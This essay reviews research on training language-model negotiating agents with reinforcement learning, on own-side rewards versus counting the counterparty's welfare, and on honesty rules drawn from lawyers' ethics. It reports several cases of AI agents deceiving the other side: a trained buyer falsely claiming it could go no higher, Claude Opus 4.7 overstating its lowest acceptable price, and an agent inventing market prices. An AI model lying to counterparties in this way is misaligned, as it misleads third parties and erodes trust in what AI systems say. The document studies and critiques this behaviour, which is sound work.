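# The other side's welfare in the rewards of negotiating and multi-agent language agents

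## What a negotiating agent is rewarded for

A negotiating agent is a computer program that bargains on behalf of a person or an organisation. It makes offers, argues for them in ordinary language, and accepts a deal or walks away. The newest agents run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Their forerunners include the 2017 negotiation bots that feigned interest in items that had no value to them, and Cicero, a 2022 program from Meta that plays the board game Diplomacy. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, expect that language models may soon sell on behalf of companies and buy on behalf of their customers.

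An agent's principal is the person or organisation it works for. AI developers use the word in much the same way. Anthropic, for example, treats itself, the businesses that build on its Claude models, and the end users as principals. The counterparty, the party on the other side of the deal, is not a principal, since the agent talks to it but does not represent it.

General-purpose models often bargain poorly when a developer only instructs them to do it. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model a budget of $56 for a beauty product listed at $70. The model opened at $50 and went to its full $56 on its second turn, which left its principal no gain. After training, the same model opened at $10 and closed at $30. Such training needs a score for each negotiation, and people disagree about what the score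 should contain.

### One item, two limits

Suppose a buyer values an item at $100 and the seller's cost is $40. The buyer loses by paying more than $100, so $100 is the buyer's reservation price, the worst price that party would still accept. The seller's reservation price is $40. Any price in between leaves both parties better off than no deal. The $60 difference is the surplus, the total gain from a deal that the two parties divide.

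The price determines how the buyer and seller divide the gains. At $85, the buyer gains $15 and the seller $45. At $70, each gains $30. This even split is also the mathematician John Nash's solution to this bargaining problem, the deal with the largest product of the two gains. That Nash product is 30 × 30 = 900 at $70, and 15 × 45 = 675 at $85.

Usually neither side knows the other's limit, and there may be no gain to divide. If the buyer valued the item at only $30, every price would leave at least one party worse off, so it would be sensible not to trade. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, designed their simulated market so that about 35% of cases have no gain to divide. An agent in this market has to find out through offers and messages whether a deal is worth making.

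Price is a distributive issue, meaning that each side's gain is the other's loss. Most contracts also contain integrative issues, where trading concessions can help both sides. Say the buyer would pay $15 extra for delivery this week, and delivery costs the seller $5. Adding delivery to the deal raises the surplus from $60 to $70, and both sides can gain if the price rises by, say, $10. Tabacof and Joglekar built their test around contracts that mix the two kinds of issue. Each contract has seven to ten terms, three to five of them distributive, and each party sees only how much the terms matter to itself.

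The two kinds of issue differ in whether they change joint welfare, the sum of what both parties gain. Adding delivery raises joint welfare from $60 to $70, while moving the price from $70 to $85 leaves it at $60 because the seller gains the $15 that the buyer loses.

### How the training works

In reinforcement learning, the agent conducts complete negotiations, a program scores each final deal, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. Liu and colleagues score their buyer by its budget minus the price, divided by its budget minus the seller's cost. For the $100 item, that is (100 − price) / 60. A deal at $70 scores 0.5, a deal at $55 scores 0.75, and a deal at the seller's cost scores the maximum of 1. Failed talks score 0. If the buyer offers more than its budget, the negotiation ends with a score of −1, which teaches the agent to stay within its principal's budget.

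A common way to train a model on these scores is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model negotiates the same case several times, and the dialogues differ because it picks its words partly at random. Bergemann and colleagues sample eight dialogues per case, and Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) sample sixteen in *Used Car Salesbots?*. In a smaller example with four dialogues, the buyer's agent pays $80, pays $70, pays $55, and fails to agree. The scores are 0.33, 0.5, 0.75 and 0, with an average of about 0.4. GRPO then makes the agent's words more probable in the $70 and $55 dialogues, which scored above average, and less probable in the other two. The increase is largest for the $55 dialogue. A further penalty keeps the model from drifting far from where it started.

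Each attempt is compared with the average of repeated attempts at the same case because cases differ so much. For a buyer, a $55 deal is excellent when the seller's cost is $50 but mediocre when it is $10. The average shows what a given case allows.

Every word the agent produced in a dialogue gets the same credit. This matters for the counterparty because, when the score is based on price alone, training makes the agent more likely to repeat what it said before getting a low price, whether that was a sound argument or a false claim.

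Researchers score failed talks differently. Tabacof and Joglekar give their seller a reward between 0 and 1 for a deal and −0.3 for no deal, so even the worst contract on offer scores higher than walking away. Bergemann and colleagues found that first training their models to imitate sample negotiations made them hold out for better terms and close fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then brought the number of deals back up, but on less favorable terms. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which gave the agent no way to tell a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance. So even when a reward counts only the principal's result, its designer still has to make decisions about what the principal wants.

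The agent also needs an opponent to practise against. Bergemann and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose behaviour did not change during training. A fixed opponent keeps the agent's task stable and avoids the risk that two learning agents settle into a pattern that works only between them. But the agent may learn the habits of that one opponent rather than how to bargain. Tabacof and Joglekar saw something like this when they trained their smallest seller with much larger adjustments per step than usual. Its improvement came mostly against the test buyer from the same model family as its training buyers.

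The alternative is self-play, which *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes as refining a strategy by trial and error against one's own copies. The opponent can also be an earlier version of the agent. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a buyer against a fixed seller, a seller against a fixed buyer, and a single model in both roles. Even when one model played both roles, the roles did not share a goal, because each scored dialogue rewarded the model for only one role's result, sometimes the buyer's and sometimes the seller's.

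### Where the counterparty enters

In all of these set-ups, the counterparty is part of the agent's environment. Liu and colleagues explicitly treat the negotiation as a single-agent problem from the buyer's side, with the seller as a changing part of the environment. The buyer receives the seller's replies as text to respond to, but the seller's gains are not part of its input or its reward.

The seller's cost appears in the reward formula only in the divisor, where it helps set the scale for the buyer's savings. Every dialogue in a GRPO group concerns the same item with the same $60 surplus, so dividing by 60 does not change how the deals rank. A reward that counts only the principal's result is an own-side reward.

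An own-side reward is the same whether the agent takes value from the counterparty or creates it with them, and the proportions of the two can vary. Tabacof and Joglekar compared their two larger trained sellers with the same models before training. Under their standard settings, the buyer's loss was 88% and 93% of the seller's gain, and joint welfare did not change detectably. When they tripled the learning rate, which governs the size of each adjustment, the buyer's loss was about half of the seller's gain and joint welfare rose. The reward was identical in both cases. They trained each version only once and chose this analysis after seeing the results, so the exact shares deserve little weight, but it is hard to conclude from them that an own-side reward always produces a pure transfer, or that it never does.

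Liu and colleagues' set-up does protect the seller in one way, by using software to intercept any reply in which the seller would go below its cost. They did this to stop the buyer from learning to exploit mistaken concessions, but it also means the buyer never meets a seller it could push into a loss. A real counterparty has that protection only if someone built it in.

### Three kinds of harm

"Harm to the other side" covers three different things in this literature, and an agent can do any one of them without the others.

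The mildest case is a hard but truthful bargain. A seller's agent asks $95 for the item worth $100 to the buyer, says nothing false, and refuses to lower the price. A buyer who accepts gains $5 of a possible $60, which is still better than no deal.

An agent can also mislead the other side, whatever price they agree on. In one negotiation that Miceli-Barone and colleagues reproduce, Claude Opus 4.7, with no special training, was selling a loaf of bread. Its reservation price was $1.32, but it told the buyer it could not go below $2.30, and the deal closed there. The buyer's limit was $2.64, so the buyer still gained 34 cents, but it agreed to the deal on false information.

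The worst outcome for the counterparty is a deal that leaves it poorer than no deal would have. The same researchers trained one seller whose average price landed just beyond the buyer's limit, which would be $101.50 on the scale of the $100 item. Under their rules the price is the midpoint between two offers that have met or crossed, so it can exceed the buyer's limit only if the buyer bids above that limit. The result therefore reflects both the seller's pressure and the buyer's weakness. Losing deals also occur between models with no extra training in bargaining. In cases where no price suited both sides, Bergemann and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of its negotiations with OpenAI's o3, while o3 never did so against itself.

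Joint welfare is a poor measure for detecting deceptive or ruinous bargains. If a buyer pays $105 for an item worth $100 to the buyer and $40 to the seller, the buyer loses $5, the seller gains $65, and the sum is $60. When price is the only issue, the sum is the same at any price, as long as a deal closes. The Nash product, which multiplies the two sides' gains, falls as the split becomes more lopsided and turns negative once one side loses.

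Withholding information, misleading and lying need to be distinguished. The seller with a cost of $40 withholds information if it doesn't disclose that cost. It misleads if it truthfully says that one such item sold for $95 last month but omits the ten that sold for $60. It lies if it says it cannot go below $80.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues turn these distinctions into a scale from 0 to 4. A lie scores 0, and a misleading but technically true claim scores 1. Withholding information without misleading scores 2, which they treat as neutral. Openness in pursuit of one's own interest scores 3, and helping the other side against one's own interest scores 4. Another language model, GPT-5.2, assigns the scores after reading the dialogue and both reservation prices. The researchers use words like "lying" as metaphors and do not attribute real intentions to the models. Someone who thinks a seller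 owes the buyer its cost figure would put the neutral point higher.

In practice, it is easy to mistake a lie for a tactic. The trained buyer with the $56 budget closed its deal at $30 with the words "I can go no higher. That's my best offer." Liu and colleagues present this as skilled persuasion, but it was also false, since the buyer could have gone $26 higher. A plain falsehood about one's own limit scores 0 on the scale above.

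### When both sides bargain hard

Hao and colleagues sort interactions between agents into cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive. Bargaining is mixed-motive because the parties compete over the price but both want a deal. In such settings, an agent's payoff can be a weighted mix of its private result and a shared one. An own-side reward puts all the weight on the private result.

This can leave everyone worse off. Suppose the buyer and the seller of the $100 item can each deal openly or bargain hard. If both deal openly, they settle at $70 and each gains $30. If only one bargains hard, the price moves $15 in that side's favour. If both bargain hard, a third of their talks fail and the rest settle at $70, so each gains $20 on average.

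| Average gains (buyer, seller) | Seller deals openly | Seller bargains hard |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer deals openly | $30, $30 | $15, $45 |
| Buyer bargains hard | $45, $15 | $20, $20 |

If the seller deals openly, the buyer gets $45 by bargaining hard and $30 by dealing openly. If the seller bargains hard, the buyer gets $20 by bargaining hard and $15 by dealing openly. The buyer therefore earns more by bargaining hard either way, and so does the seller, so each ends up with $20 when both could have had $30. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can do better by changing course alone. It is also a social dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by being selfish but all do worse if all are selfish. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that several language models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning in a set of such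 games consistently moved towards greedy play, and that the effect recurred across model families.

There are four main views of what the training should contain.

1. The reward should count the principal's result and nothing else.
2. The goal may stay one-sided, but the agent should work under an honesty constraint, a rule on what it may say that leaves that goal unchanged.
3. The counterparty's result belongs in the reward itself, at some welfare weight α, so that a dollar gained by the counterparty counts as much as α dollars gained by the principal.
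4. Cooperation should depend on how the other side behaves, as with the agents in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that learned to cooperate with cooperators and punish those who exploit them.

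## The view that the agent should be rewarded only for its principal's result

People who send an agent to buy the $100 item want it to pay $55 rather than $85. If the agent counted the seller's dollars equally with its principal's, it would have no reason to prefer the lower price, because the buyer's and seller's gains add up to $60 at either price. An own-side reward avoids this problem by making the agent represent only one party.

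*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language agent should act as a delegate, a system that a person trusts with their preferences and authorises to act on them. A delegate has to protect its principal's private information, judge when to concede, and reject deals that would sacrifice the principal's interests. Chatbot training favours openness and agreement, which suit an assistant but make a negotiator easy to exploit.

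The law of agency, which covers acting on someone else's behalf, places a similar duty on people. A lawyer or estate agent must act loyally for their client and owes no such loyalty to the other party. But an estate agent who lies to a buyer about a leaking roof can be liable, whatever the seller wanted. The legal comparison therefore supports giving a language agent a one-sided goal better than it supports rewarding it only for its principal's result.

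A one-sided agent also leaves the counterparty free to look after itself. The seller with a cost of $40 can refuse an offer of $35, try another buyer, or send an agent of its own. If both sides have loyal representatives, neither has to work out what would be fair to the other side.

Another argument for this view is that the principal's gain is easier to measure. A program can compute it from the principal's budget and the final price. The seller's gain depends on a cost that only the seller knows and has a reason to overstate. Suppose a buyer's agent has a budget of $100 and aims to split the surplus evenly. If the seller truthfully reports a cost of $40, the agent offers $70. If the seller claims a cost of $70 instead, the agent offers $85, and the seller earns $15 more by misreporting.

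This argument is strong for real negotiations and weaker for simulated ones, where the designer has assigned both sides' limits. Liu and colleagues already use the seller's cost to scale their buyer's score. Hua and colleagues use the counterparty's private information more heavily. In their games, two players divide items, and a program uses both players' private values to find divisions in which neither player could do better without the other doing worse, and neither would prefer the other's share. The agent's score rises most steeply around its best result among these divisions.

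With the benchmark at half the maximum, improving the principal's result from 40% to 60% of the maximum adds about 0.29 to the score, while improving it from 80% to 100% adds about 0.13. This is still an own-side reward, since the agent earns more for every gain to its principal, but the agent has less to gain from risking the deal for the last few points than it would under a linear reward. Anyone who can compute such a benchmark can also compute what the counterparty gained, so ignorance of the counterparty's welfare is a poor reason to leave it out of simulated training. That ignorance is still a concern after training, when an agent trained to care about the seller's gain has to estimate it from what the seller claims.

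### Agents that give too much away

Many models represent their principals badly without special training, which also supports this view. Hua and colleagues started with a small Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. As a buyer in a simulated marketplace, it opened on average at 96% of its maximum price, and 62% of its opening messages revealed that limit or mentioned its budget. In another price game, where its target was $209 for an item listed at $275, it opened at $209 and ended up accepting $275.

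Being accommodating doesn't necessarily lead to more deals either. Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025. As a buyer, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded fastest, and it had both the smallest share of the surplus (24.3%) and the lowest deal rate (86.4%) in cases where both sides could gain. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost, against roughly twice for the other models, then came down fast enough to close 95.6% of its negotiations with 77.0% of the surplus. The tournament compared whole models, so it cannot isolate the effect of a high opening price, but it is evidence against the idea that a tough negotiator must lose deals.

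Some of this softness is a failure to follow instructions, not concern for the other side. The untrained buyer in Liu and colleagues' tests offered more than its budget in about 10% of negotiations. A reward that gave some weight to the seller's welfare could still penalise such offers.

Newer general-purpose models also need less correction for softness. In Hua and colleagues' marketplace, GPT-5.5 captured 98.5% of the surplus as a buyer without any extra training, while the researchers' specially trained small model captured 83.8%. If the main reason for own-side rewards is that models are too soft, that reason may no longer apply to the strongest models.

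### Training a buyer on savings alone

Liu and colleagues show most clearly what an own-side reward can do for a principal. Their buyer and seller both started from the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They trained the buyer on 802 products from Amazon price histories and held back 128 for testing. Each training step used 512 negotiations, eight for each of 64 products, and each negotiation lasted at most six rounds. Sixty steps took about 31,000 negotiations.

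The reward for a completed deal is the formula described earlier, with one refinement:

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

Here B is the budget, P the price and C the seller's cost. The refinement is to divide by the absolute value |B − C|, which is positive even when the budget is lower than the cost. Suppose the buyer has $30 and the seller's cost is $40. The seller cannot go below $40, so the buyer's best possible score from a deal is (30 − 40) / 10 = −1, and the buyer does better by walking away, which scores 0.

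The buyer's behaviour changed in four phases:

1. In the first 12 steps, it learned to open far below its budget, where the untrained model had opened close to it. It kept more of the surplus in the deals it made.
2. Between steps 12 and 20, its opening offers became so low that many negotiations stalled and failed. The average reward stopped rising, because the failures cancelled out the gains from a few excellent deals.
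3. Between steps 20 and 30, it opened somewhat higher and the deal rate recovered.
4. From step 30 to step 60, its opening offers fell again, but this time about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal. Conversations also grew longer.

Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to "advanced persuasion". The longer conversations fit that explanation, but they would also fit if the buyer had learned how much this particular seller would concede. To find out whether the skill carried over to a new seller, they also tested the buyer against GPT-5.4, which it had not negotiated with in training. The table compares the trained buyer with GPT-5.4 as a buyer. GPT-5.4 was set to high reasoning effort throughout.

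| Seller | Buyer | Average reward | Deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model used in training | Trained buyer | 0.766 | 92.0% |
| Model used in training | GPT-5.4 | 0.402 | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Trained buyer | 0.408 | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 0.182 | 91.4% |

Against the familiar seller, the trained buyer and GPT-5.4 closed almost the same number of deals, so the trained buyer's advantage came out of the seller's share. With each product's surplus scaled to 1, the seller kept an average of about 0.52 against GPT-5.4 and about 0.15 against the trained buyer.

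The GPT-5.4 seller gave up less, and a quarter of its negotiations with the trained buyer failed. The principal gained, but the two sides together realised about 0.75 of the available surplus on the same scale, compared with 0.91 when GPT-5.4 was the buyer. Someone who thinks the agent owes loyalty only to its principal can accept this, provided the principal is indifferent between failing to get the product and paying its whole budget for it, because the reward is zero in both cases.

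In the GPT-5.4 results, Liu and colleagues report 0.408 as both the average reward and the buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals. The two cannot be equal when a quarter of the negotiations score zero. If 0.408 is the share per completed deal, the average reward would be about 0.31, and the trained buyer would still be well ahead.

Rewarding an agent only for its own side's result can also lead it towards trades that might help both sides. In Hua and colleagues' job-interview game, a worker and a recruiter negotiate over salary, holiday, position, workplace and company. The untrained worker got its preferred workplace in 39% of agreements, and the trained versions in 68–72%. In the examples the researchers describe, the trained worker held firm on position, workplace and company while negotiating over salary and holiday. Integrative bargaining creates value through concessions on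 less important issues, but the published scores cover only the trained agent, so it is unclear whether the recruiter also benefited.

These experiments compare agents trained on the principal's result with agents that were untrained or trained to imitate sample negotiations. None of the three teams trained a second agent on the same cases with a reward that also counted the counterparty's gain, so their results cannot show how much counting that gain would have lowered the principal's result.

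### Tactics that count as skill

Liu and colleagues describe the trained buyer's false claim that it could "go no higher" than $30 as "tactical finality". The seller was also bluffing when it said it couldn't go below $30, since its cost was $23.24. The buyer had opened by offering $10 and saying it was "really tight on budget". Its instructions contained a sample reply with nearly the same wording and the same $10 offer, for an apple listed at $15. At least some of the buyer's technique may therefore have come from the prompt rather than from training.

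The untrained buyer was more truthful, because it correctly said that $56 was its maximum, and it paid that amount for the same product. The seller took the whole surplus of $32.76, whereas the trained buyer kept $26 of it. This is only one pair of negotiations, but it shows why a developer who looks only at savings would prefer the trained buyer.

Liu and colleagues tracked the reward, the buyer's share of the surplus, its opening offer, the deal rate and how often the buyer exceeded its budget. They did not measure honesty, so their results do not show how often the trained buyer made false claims or how much of its gain depended on them.

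Hua and colleagues noticed a related problem in one of their price games. After the buyer learned to imitate sample negotiations, the share of its messages that referred to market prices or comparable items rose from 3.7% to 29.6%. The game supplied no such price information, so the buyer was making up some of these references, which the researchers count as a limitation. The increase came before reinforcement learning, so the own-side reward did not start it, but nothing in that reward discouraged it.

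Liu and colleagues also ran tests with a seller instructed to act sad and desperate and to beg for a better deal at every turn. The trained buyer earned an average reward of 0.695 against this seller, while GPT-5.4 earned 0.380. The researchers attribute the weaker results of general-purpose models to "artificial empathy", which they treat as a defect.

The seller was only pretending to be desperate, and its costs had not changed. An agent that gives in to pleading will lose its principal's money to anyone who learns to plead, which is a good argument for rewarding only the principal's result. But a real seller may need the sale to pay its rent, and a reward based only on the principal's result gives the agent the same score for driving the price down whether the desperation is real or feigned.

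The results give little support to the empathy explanation. GPT-5.4's average reward was 0.402 against the ordinary seller and only slightly lower, 0.380, against the pleading one. The trained buyer's reward fell more, from 0.766 to 0.695. GPT-5.4 took a smaller share than the trained buyer from both kinds of seller, which looks more like a general difference in bargaining than a particular weakness for pleading.

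### When an own-side reward fails the principal

Even someone who cares only about the principal has to choose the right reward. Hua and colleagues' training method, SocialRL, scores the principal's result once, at the end of each negotiation. Across their six tasks, they found that training made agreement depend more on the principal's interests. The effect was clearest in scheduling. An agent not trained on this task arranged a meeting in 92% of cases but got the principal's favourite available time in only 16%. After training, it arranged meetings in 74% of cases and got the favourite time in 38%.

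The comparison is imperfect, because the 92% comes from an agent that the researchers had trained on marketplace haggling and used as a stand-in for an untrained one. The reward also may not match what the principal wanted, since it gives zero both to a meeting at the principal's least favourite available time and to no meeting at all. That may be reasonable for a sales call, but most people would rather see a doctor at an awkward hour than not see one.

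Bergemann and colleagues' reinforcement learning had the opposite effect, undoing the selectivity their models had learned from sample negotiations. Imitating those negotiations had raised their 8-billion-parameter buyer's share of the surplus against GPT-4.1 from 22.4% to 40.8%. It had also made their 14-billion-parameter seller more demanding, and the seller's deal rate against GPT-4.1 had fallen from 97.3% to 49.3%. Reinforcement learning then raised the seller's deal rate to 99.0%, but the buyer's share fell to 20.4%, slightly below where it started.

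The smaller model also became worse at protecting its principal from losses. When no price suited both sides, it still made a deal as the seller with o3-mini in 4.0% of negotiations before any training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. Bergemann and colleagues blame their reward, which scores a losing deal no worse than a sensible refusal. They suggest explicitly penalizing deals beyond the principal's limit, as Liu and colleagues' reward already does.

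That explanation is probably incomplete. Hua and colleagues' marketplace reward also gives zero both for no deal and for a price beyond the buyer's limit, yet their buyer learned to hold out for low prices. In their marketplace, there was always a price that suited both sides, but in about a third of Bergemann and colleagues' cases there was none. The models, opponents and training algorithms also differed. Bergemann and colleagues describe their training as a pilot study with two model sizes and one training opponent, so it is too early to say which difference mattered most.

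Training an agent for one kind of negotiation may make it represent its principal worse in another. When Hua and colleagues trained an agent only on marketplace haggling, its score in another game about price rose from 0.32 to 0.50, but its score in a job-interview game fell from 0.48 to 0.37.

These are faults in how developers measure or teach the principal's interests, and a supporter of own-side rewards can try to fix them without giving the counterparty any weight.

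### What has to protect the counterparty

The harder objection is that this reward includes nothing to protect the counterparty, whom the agent doesn't represent. The view is defensible only if refusal, law or competition can protect the counterparty instead.

When both sides are competent, they can avoid most losing deals by refusing them. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, each model accepted a deal beyond its own limit in fewer than 1% of the negotiations where some price suited both sides. Losing deals were more common when no such price existed and a strong buyer faced a weaker seller. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash both sold to o3 at a loss in such cases, Gemini-2.5-Flash in 9.5% of them. The models the researchers trained themselves caused almost no such mistakes in their opponents, so training an agent for its own side's result doesn't automatically produce one that can push others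 into losses.

A counterparty that sends an equally capable agent is better protected, but it isn't guaranteed an even split. When o3 negotiated with itself in cases where both sides could gain, the seller took 67.7% of the surplus. Bergemann and colleagues link the sellers' general advantage to the rules, which let the seller name the first price.

Whether a counterparty refuses also depends on what it knows. The seller that accepted $30 could have refused, and it made a profit of $6.76. But it decided after hearing a false claim about the buyer's limit, and a party that believes such a claim cannot tell that it might have earned more by holding out.

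Law could discourage false claims if it covered them and someone could detect them. In Liu and colleagues' simulator, the buyer writes its private reasoning in a section that software removes before the seller receives the message. The seller never learns the budget, even after the negotiation. A real counterparty in that position would have no reason to complain, so legal protection would require records that an investigator or court could examine.

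These experiments provide less evidence about competition than about any other protection. Each negotiation has one buyer and one seller, and neither can take a better offer from someone else. In a real market, a seller offered $45 for its $40 item might find another buyer willing to pay $70, and an agent that bargained too hard would lose the deal. A high score in a two-party simulation doesn't show whether real markets would protect sellers with weak agents in this way.

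## The view that the agent owes the other side honesty but no share of the gains

Under this view, a seller's agent may ask $95 for the item that cost its principal $40, keep that cost to itself and turn down every lower offer. It may pursue only its principal's gain, but it must not claim that the item cost $85. If a buyer who values the item at $100 pays $95 after a truthful negotiation, the agent has wronged nobody, although the buyer gets only $5 of the $60 surplus.

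### Why honesty but not a share

If anything makes a hard bargain fair, it is that the other side could have refused. Suppose the buyer pays $95 because the agent invented a rival who had offered $94. The buyer still gains $5, as it would after a truthful negotiation at that price. But it agreed because of a lie, so its agreement is poor evidence that it would have paid $95 if it had known the truth. People who think the freedom to refuse protects the other side therefore have their own reason to want an honesty rule.

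Honesty also makes trade easier. If agents routinely lie, a buyer has to ignore even a true statement that a laptop has a new battery, and will offer less or go elsewhere. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes Anthropic's broader argument that as AI systems become more capable and influential, people need to be able to trust what the systems tell them. The argument is especially strong for negotiating agents because one model may bargain for thousands of principals. A buyer who catches it lying for one of them has reason to doubt it when it represents the others.

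Honesty is also easier to check than an even split. To check the claim "I can't go below $80", a program needs only the seller's limit, which the agent already has. An agent that aimed for an even split would also need the buyer's limit, which the buyer has a reason to misstate. The advantage is smaller for claims about the outside world, because checking a claim about a roof, for example, requires knowing the roof's condition.

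The honesty rule may leave the principal with a worse deal. Liu and colleagues' trained buyer closed its $30 deal with a false claim about its limit. An honest buyer could have offered $30, declined to discuss its budget and waited. Liu and colleagues didn't test an honest version, so it is unknown whether the seller would have accepted.

### What lawyers may say about a client's limit

Some human negotiators already work under a rule of this kind. The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct for lawyers, and US states adopt their own versions. Under Model Rule 4.1(a), a lawyer acting for a client must not tell outsiders anything about the law, or about a material fact, that the lawyer knows to be untrue. PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"* applies this rule to negotiation.

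The official commentary says that, by convention, estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement are ordinarily not statements of material fact in a negotiation. The law firm Stinson discusses a lawyer who says that $12 a share is "all I will offer" when the client has authorised $15. The firm reads the commentary as implying that nobody in a negotiation should rely on such statements. Todd, writing for the District of Columbia Bar, concludes that the rule "permits a degree of guile".

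The exception has limits. According to the State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others*, a specific and verifiable falsehood, such as a wrong cost figure, goes beyond acceptable posturing. *Office of the General Counsel* describes disciplinary cases that also bar a lawyer from hiding a client's death when settling a case and from misstating how much insurance is available. *Negotiation Ethics for Real World Interactions (Part II)* stresses the word "ordinarily" in the commentary, which leaves room for some statements about price or intentions to count as material facts.

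So a lawyer selling the $100 item could probably say "my client won't take less than $80" but not "it cost my client $85". The two statements mislead the buyer in much the same way, since both suggest that an offer of $60 is hopeless. The legal distinction seems to make sense only if buyers discount the first statement and believe the second.

The trained buyer's false "I can go no higher" looks like the kind of statement that the commentary excuses. The market prices that Hua and colleagues' buyer sometimes made up don't look like that kind of statement, because they were claims about facts outside the negotiation. A developer who copied the lawyers' rule would forbid the invented prices but allow the bluff about the budget.

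### Whether bluffing is a kind of lying that matters

The best-known defence of bluffing comes from Albert Carr, who compared business to poker in *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (1968). A poker player who bets heavily on a weak hand hasn't wronged anyone, because the other players expect it. Carr argued that business has its own rules too, and that bluffing within them doesn't reflect badly on a person's character. The obvious objection is that poker players know the rules and choose to play, whereas someone selling a used sofa to a company's agent may not know the customs or realise that the agent is bluffing.

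Kim and colleagues (2021) build a more careful defence in *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* and apply it to machines. They cite the philosopher Alan Strudler and the legal scholar G. Richard Shell for the view that some lies in negotiation are neither unethical nor illegal and can help both parties reach a deal. On their account, a speaker lies by asserting something they don't believe. The lie is unethical if it breaches trust, which it does when convention makes it reasonable for the listener to think the speaker is inviting trust on that subject.

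Two conversations about a used car illustrate the test. In one, a dealer falsely says that the car can't be bought in the area for less than $25,000, and the customer falsely gives a budget of $20,000. Neither assumes the other's figure is true, so Kim and colleagues see no breach of trust. In the other, the dealer falsely says that the firm's mechanics recently certified the airbags. This lie is unethical because customers expect the truth about safety.

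They add three arguments for permitting price bluffs. The first is that everyone can bluff about prices and still achieve their aims, so the practice can be universal. The second is that the parties know the risk and have in effect consented to it. The third is that bluffing tends to increase the total benefit to both sides. The third is the weakest, because a bluff can also make a possible deal fail and they give no measurements to support the claim.

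Kim and colleagues also describe an honest dealer whose lowest price is $32,000. The customer assumes that this is an opening position, offers $26,000, and leaves feeling slighted when the dealer won't lower the price. Kim and colleagues conclude that a chatbot that never lies can be worse for both sides than one that lies only where it is ethical to do so. But the example supports strict honesty at least as well. If the customer was willing to pay $32,000, the deal failed because the customer had learned from other dealers' bluffs to disbelieve a true statement. Kim and colleagues say that the dealer needed a reliable way to show he was telling the truth, and an agent with a published and tested honesty rule might have one.

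Their economic model has a similar implication. Suppose a seller's agent exaggerates an item's value by *a* dollars, and each dollar it claims raises the buyer's estimate by λ dollars, where λ lies between 0 and 1. The exaggeration has an expected cost *c(a)*, for example in lost reputation. The agent does best by exaggerating up to the point where

c′(a) = λ

A seller's agent gains from exaggerating until one more dollar of exaggeration costs as much as it brings in. The more buyers rely on the agent's word, the more it gains by exaggerating. Buyers who know the usual amount of exaggeration subtract it, so the lie no longer misleads them. But they can't tell which sellers are honest, so if they expect $10 of exaggeration, they treat a truthful $100 as $90.

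The defence of bluffing therefore depends on what people expect from a machine, which Kim and colleagues accept is an open empirical question. People might trust a chatbot on every subject, including price, and a chatbot gives none of the facial cues that can warn a listener. Expectations also differ between countries, so by this test a price bluff that is acceptable in the United States would be unethical in a Scandinavian country where negotiators expect full disclosure. The researchers were running surveys on these points but had no results to report. Without such evidence, a developer has little reason to assume that customers discount an agent's bluffs.

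The table compares the lawyers' rule and the trust test with a simple ban on false claims. The seller's limit is $40 in each case.

| What the seller's agent does | Model Rule 4.1 | Trust test | Ban on all false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it can't go below $80 | Usually allowed | Allowed where buyers expect bluffs | Forbidden |
| Says the item cost $85 | Normally forbidden | Depends on what buyers expect | Forbidden |
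| Falsely says a mechanic checked the airbags | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Mentions one sale at $95 but not ten at $60 | Forbidden if it amounts to a false statement | Not directly covered | Allowed |

### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its models, gives the most direct written instruction on negotiation. Claude is to be "honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation scenario" without representing that party's interests. This is close to the view that the agent owes only honesty, though "considerate" goes somewhat further. Anthropic also distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude should follow from those whose interests it should weigh, and puts third parties in the latter group. It doesn't say how much their interests should count.

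The passage is about people. When the other party is an AI agent, Anthropic wants Claude to be courteous if the agent is, and allows Claude to be suspicious if the agent turns hostile. Claude should keep the same core values in both cases.

Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match these intentions. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' bread sale, Claude Opus 4.7 overstated the lowest price it could accept. A lawyer might get away with this, but it is hard to reconcile with a plain instruction to be honest with the other party.

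OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises two that bear on counterparties. Honesty and transparency requires a model to tell the truth about its knowledge and actions, and to admit when it is unsure. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people its work affects. Read literally, these definitions would cover a seller's false claim about its limit, but they don't settle whether a conventional bluff counts as untruthful.

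An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) listed deception among the high-risk activities that agents had to avoid "unless explicitly authorized by applicable instructions". A rule with this exception offers the counterparty little protection in a negotiation, where the person giving the instructions may be the one who profits from the lie. The same document had a separate section on not lying, so the exception alone doesn't show that a client could order a bluff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in philosophy and practice to the one it replaced.

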